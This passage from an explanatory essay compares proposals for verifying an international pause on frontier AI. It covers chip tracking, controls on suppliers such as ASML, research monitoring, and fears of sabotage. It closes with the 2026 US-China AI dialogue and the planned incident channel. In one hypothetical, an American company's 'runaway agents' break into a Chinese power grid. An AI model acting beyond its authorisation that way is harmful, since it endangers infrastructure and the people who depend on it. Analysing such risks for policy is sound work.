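Even a perfect chip count loses its value if researchers keep finding ways to do more with each chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the authorities.

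The hardwired pause is just as vulnerable to gains in training efficiency. If a forbidden model needs 300,000 chips today, it would need about 1,200 after five years and only five chips after ten years. The Berkeley professors say that the pause could last "a decade or more, depending on factors such as the pace of gains" in training efficiency, but it would last that long only if those gains became much smaller.

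Limits on computing power might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need large computers to discover and test many of their ideas. One commenter on Plan A estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gives no evidence. If a pause stopped that share of progress, the same model would still need 100,000 chips after ten years. Whether a long pause is feasible may depend more on this share than on inspections.

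Progress can also jump suddenly, which average rates don't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues worry that another such discovery would come with little warning.

For that reason their draft bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would defeat the inspections. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. These measures could expose a large or careless program, but they can't detect an idea that nobody has used yet, or research that AI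 does with few people involved.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and requires researchers to publish their ideas. Other countries can then see what the leading projects have discovered, and the public can judge whether a safety argument is any good. A project would arouse suspicion if its models were much better than its published methods could produce. The danger is that publishing a very efficient method would give it to everybody at once, including countries and groups outside the agreement.

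A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion would therefore let only vetted researchers see advanced work and permanently station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the dangerous method and could run it in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but he was open to stricter rules if that harm could be limited.

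Verification through interviews and published papers requires no new technology, but governments lack a shared definition of the research they want to stop and reliable protection for people who report it. The UN paper lists whistleblower protection as a verification method and says that companies' self-reports do not replace outside checks.

### Controlling the suppliers

The most advanced chips require machines that only ASML makes, and ASML depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI Breakout Time* observes that inspectors can follow purchases of $400 million much more easily than purchases of $40,000. A country that wanted to make its own machine would first need cutting-edge lasers and optics, and inspectors could watch those supply chains too.

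Controlling these suppliers would catch an attempt to build a secret factory for the best chips, but it would not cover the millions of chips already in use or chips made with older machines.

That limitation complicates a deal with China, because Chinese companies already have to make their chips without ASML's best machines. Control of ASML would reassure China that American companies and their suppliers had stopped, but the United States would need inspectors in Chinese factories to get the same reassurance. China also has leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking needs. Each country could respond to a violation by cutting off something the other wants.

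Export licenses for these machines already exist, but there are no factory inspections that can distinguish training chips from chips that can only run models. No one makes run-only chips in nearly the numbers the hardwired pause would need.

### Answering the fear of a crash program

Each design leaves countries with different means to race ahead if the agreement fails. Plan A leaves them the most, because they keep adding data centers for years, and the more compute a country has, the less time the other side has to respond. Plan A relies on open research for protection, since a country that can read its rival's research has less reason to assume the worst. Flyorov inferred that the United States was secretly building a bomb because papers had stopped appearing. Even the critic who wants to restrict publication admits that hiding American work from China alone would encourage China to invest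 more.

One participant in the same discussion prefers the reverse of Plan A, with tight limits on compute and slower but continuing progress in algorithms. He thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

MIRI's draft also lets countries keep their chips, under guard. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone might use them for a quick breakout. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft doesn't go that far because people would lose the AI they use now. It relies instead on good inspections and on governments that are willing to act.

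The hardwired pause would eventually leave a country that broke the agreement with the fewest useful chips to race with. That country would have to restart production of the forbidden chips, and others could notice this long before the chips had trained anything. In Gan's model, an agreement weakens as chips accumulate, but under the hardwired pause the stock of useful chips would shrink, though better algorithms would offset some of this. The early years would be the most dangerous because the old chips would still be in place and governments would still be learning how many exist.

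### Answering the fear of sabotage

A rival has less reason to attack a project if it can see that the project has stopped and could not restart quickly. By that standard, the hardwired pause gives the best protection once the old chips are gone. Plan A lets a rival see the research, but the plan's large data centers would remain tempting targets in a crisis.

MIRI's draft treats sabotage as a last resort against violators, after diplomacy and sanctions have failed. An honest country is safer under this rule than with no agreement, because its rivals can raise their suspicions formally before resorting to sabotage. But the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and each would rely heavily on its own spies. If one accused the other, the accused would be one of the two members judging the case. The agreement would therefore work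 better against a small country that both wanted to stop than against the United States or China.

### Objections to the designs

The most serious objection is that a government could run a secret project while its inspectors monitored other countries' projects. In 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that large secret state facilities existed yet, and they treated this as a reason to act before anyone built one. They acknowledged that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the proposed agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

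The Berkeley professors reply that governments would be playing a repeated game, in which a government that cheats gains once and then loses the benefits of cooperation for years. They also cite the containment of nuclear weapons. The argument is good as long as there will be more rounds, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would not care much about its reputation afterwards. The argument therefore depends on inspections that would catch a cheating government before it gained that advantage, and critics doubt that inspections would be good enough.

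An agreement between only the United States and China would also leave developers in other countries unrestricted, and Scher and colleagues think the closest of them would catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two governments to bring in almost every other country with security guarantees, access to AI, and sanctions if necessary. The two governments have enough influence to do this, but they have rarely used it together.

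Some people fear what governments would do with the powers that a pause gives them. The MIRI draft would put AI chips in central facilities and have the authorities track researchers. It acknowledges that governments could abuse this, and proposes narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. It also argues that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is an argument against racing, but not against strict national regulation without worldwide surveillance. The hardwired pause would concentrate power in a more ordinary way, because a law forbidding new models would protect the owners of approved ones from new competitors. The professors say that regulators would have to stop those owners from exploiting this.

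A pause would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept losses for industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead, and argue that no government would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction from any other technology. People who think extinction is far less likely will not find these losses reasonable. The professors propose "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training chips for work they declared and others could see. Those sites might save some of the medical and scientific benefits, but they would also give a few governments a supply of the chips the agreement was meant to remove.

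### What the two governments have agreed

Officials in Washington and Beijing have not publicly taken up any of these designs. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

What they have is a dialogue. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on September 24 that they had just held the first round, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments issued nearly identical statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called this the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next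 exchange by November. The Chinese statement called it the AI Dialogue. Trump claimed that Xi liked the new name, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The planned AI incident channel could prevent misunderstandings that might lead to retaliation. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could at least tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A call could also give a government time to ask for proof that a project has halted, though the call itself couldn't provide that proof.

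Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations before the November round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Six days later, Washington announced its new limits on Chinese access to overseas computing, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

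Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The article mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the incident channel was still an agreement in principle and that its scope was unclear.

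The American side then described more than the Chinese side had. Trump told reporters on November 20 that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this. The agreement Bessent described goes somewhat further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover how fast either country develops AI.

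By early December neither government had offered to slow down. Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told the Shenzhen summit that people had to watch AI carefully. He might not consider a deal between two countries globalist. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, which he calls the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. China says it wants to cooperate on safety and keep AI under control, but on December 4 its foreign ministry condemned American export controls as a "technological iron curtain". China has also proposed its own controls on exports of Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

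Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. IFP recommends going a little further, by using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. MIRI's plan for introducing its treaty in stages also starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. For example, experts from both countries could use one ordinary data center to test the methods for checking what chips are being used for. The test would not commit either government to a pause, and it would show whether the methods work when the people being inspected have a reason to cheat.

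Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. Their trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027.
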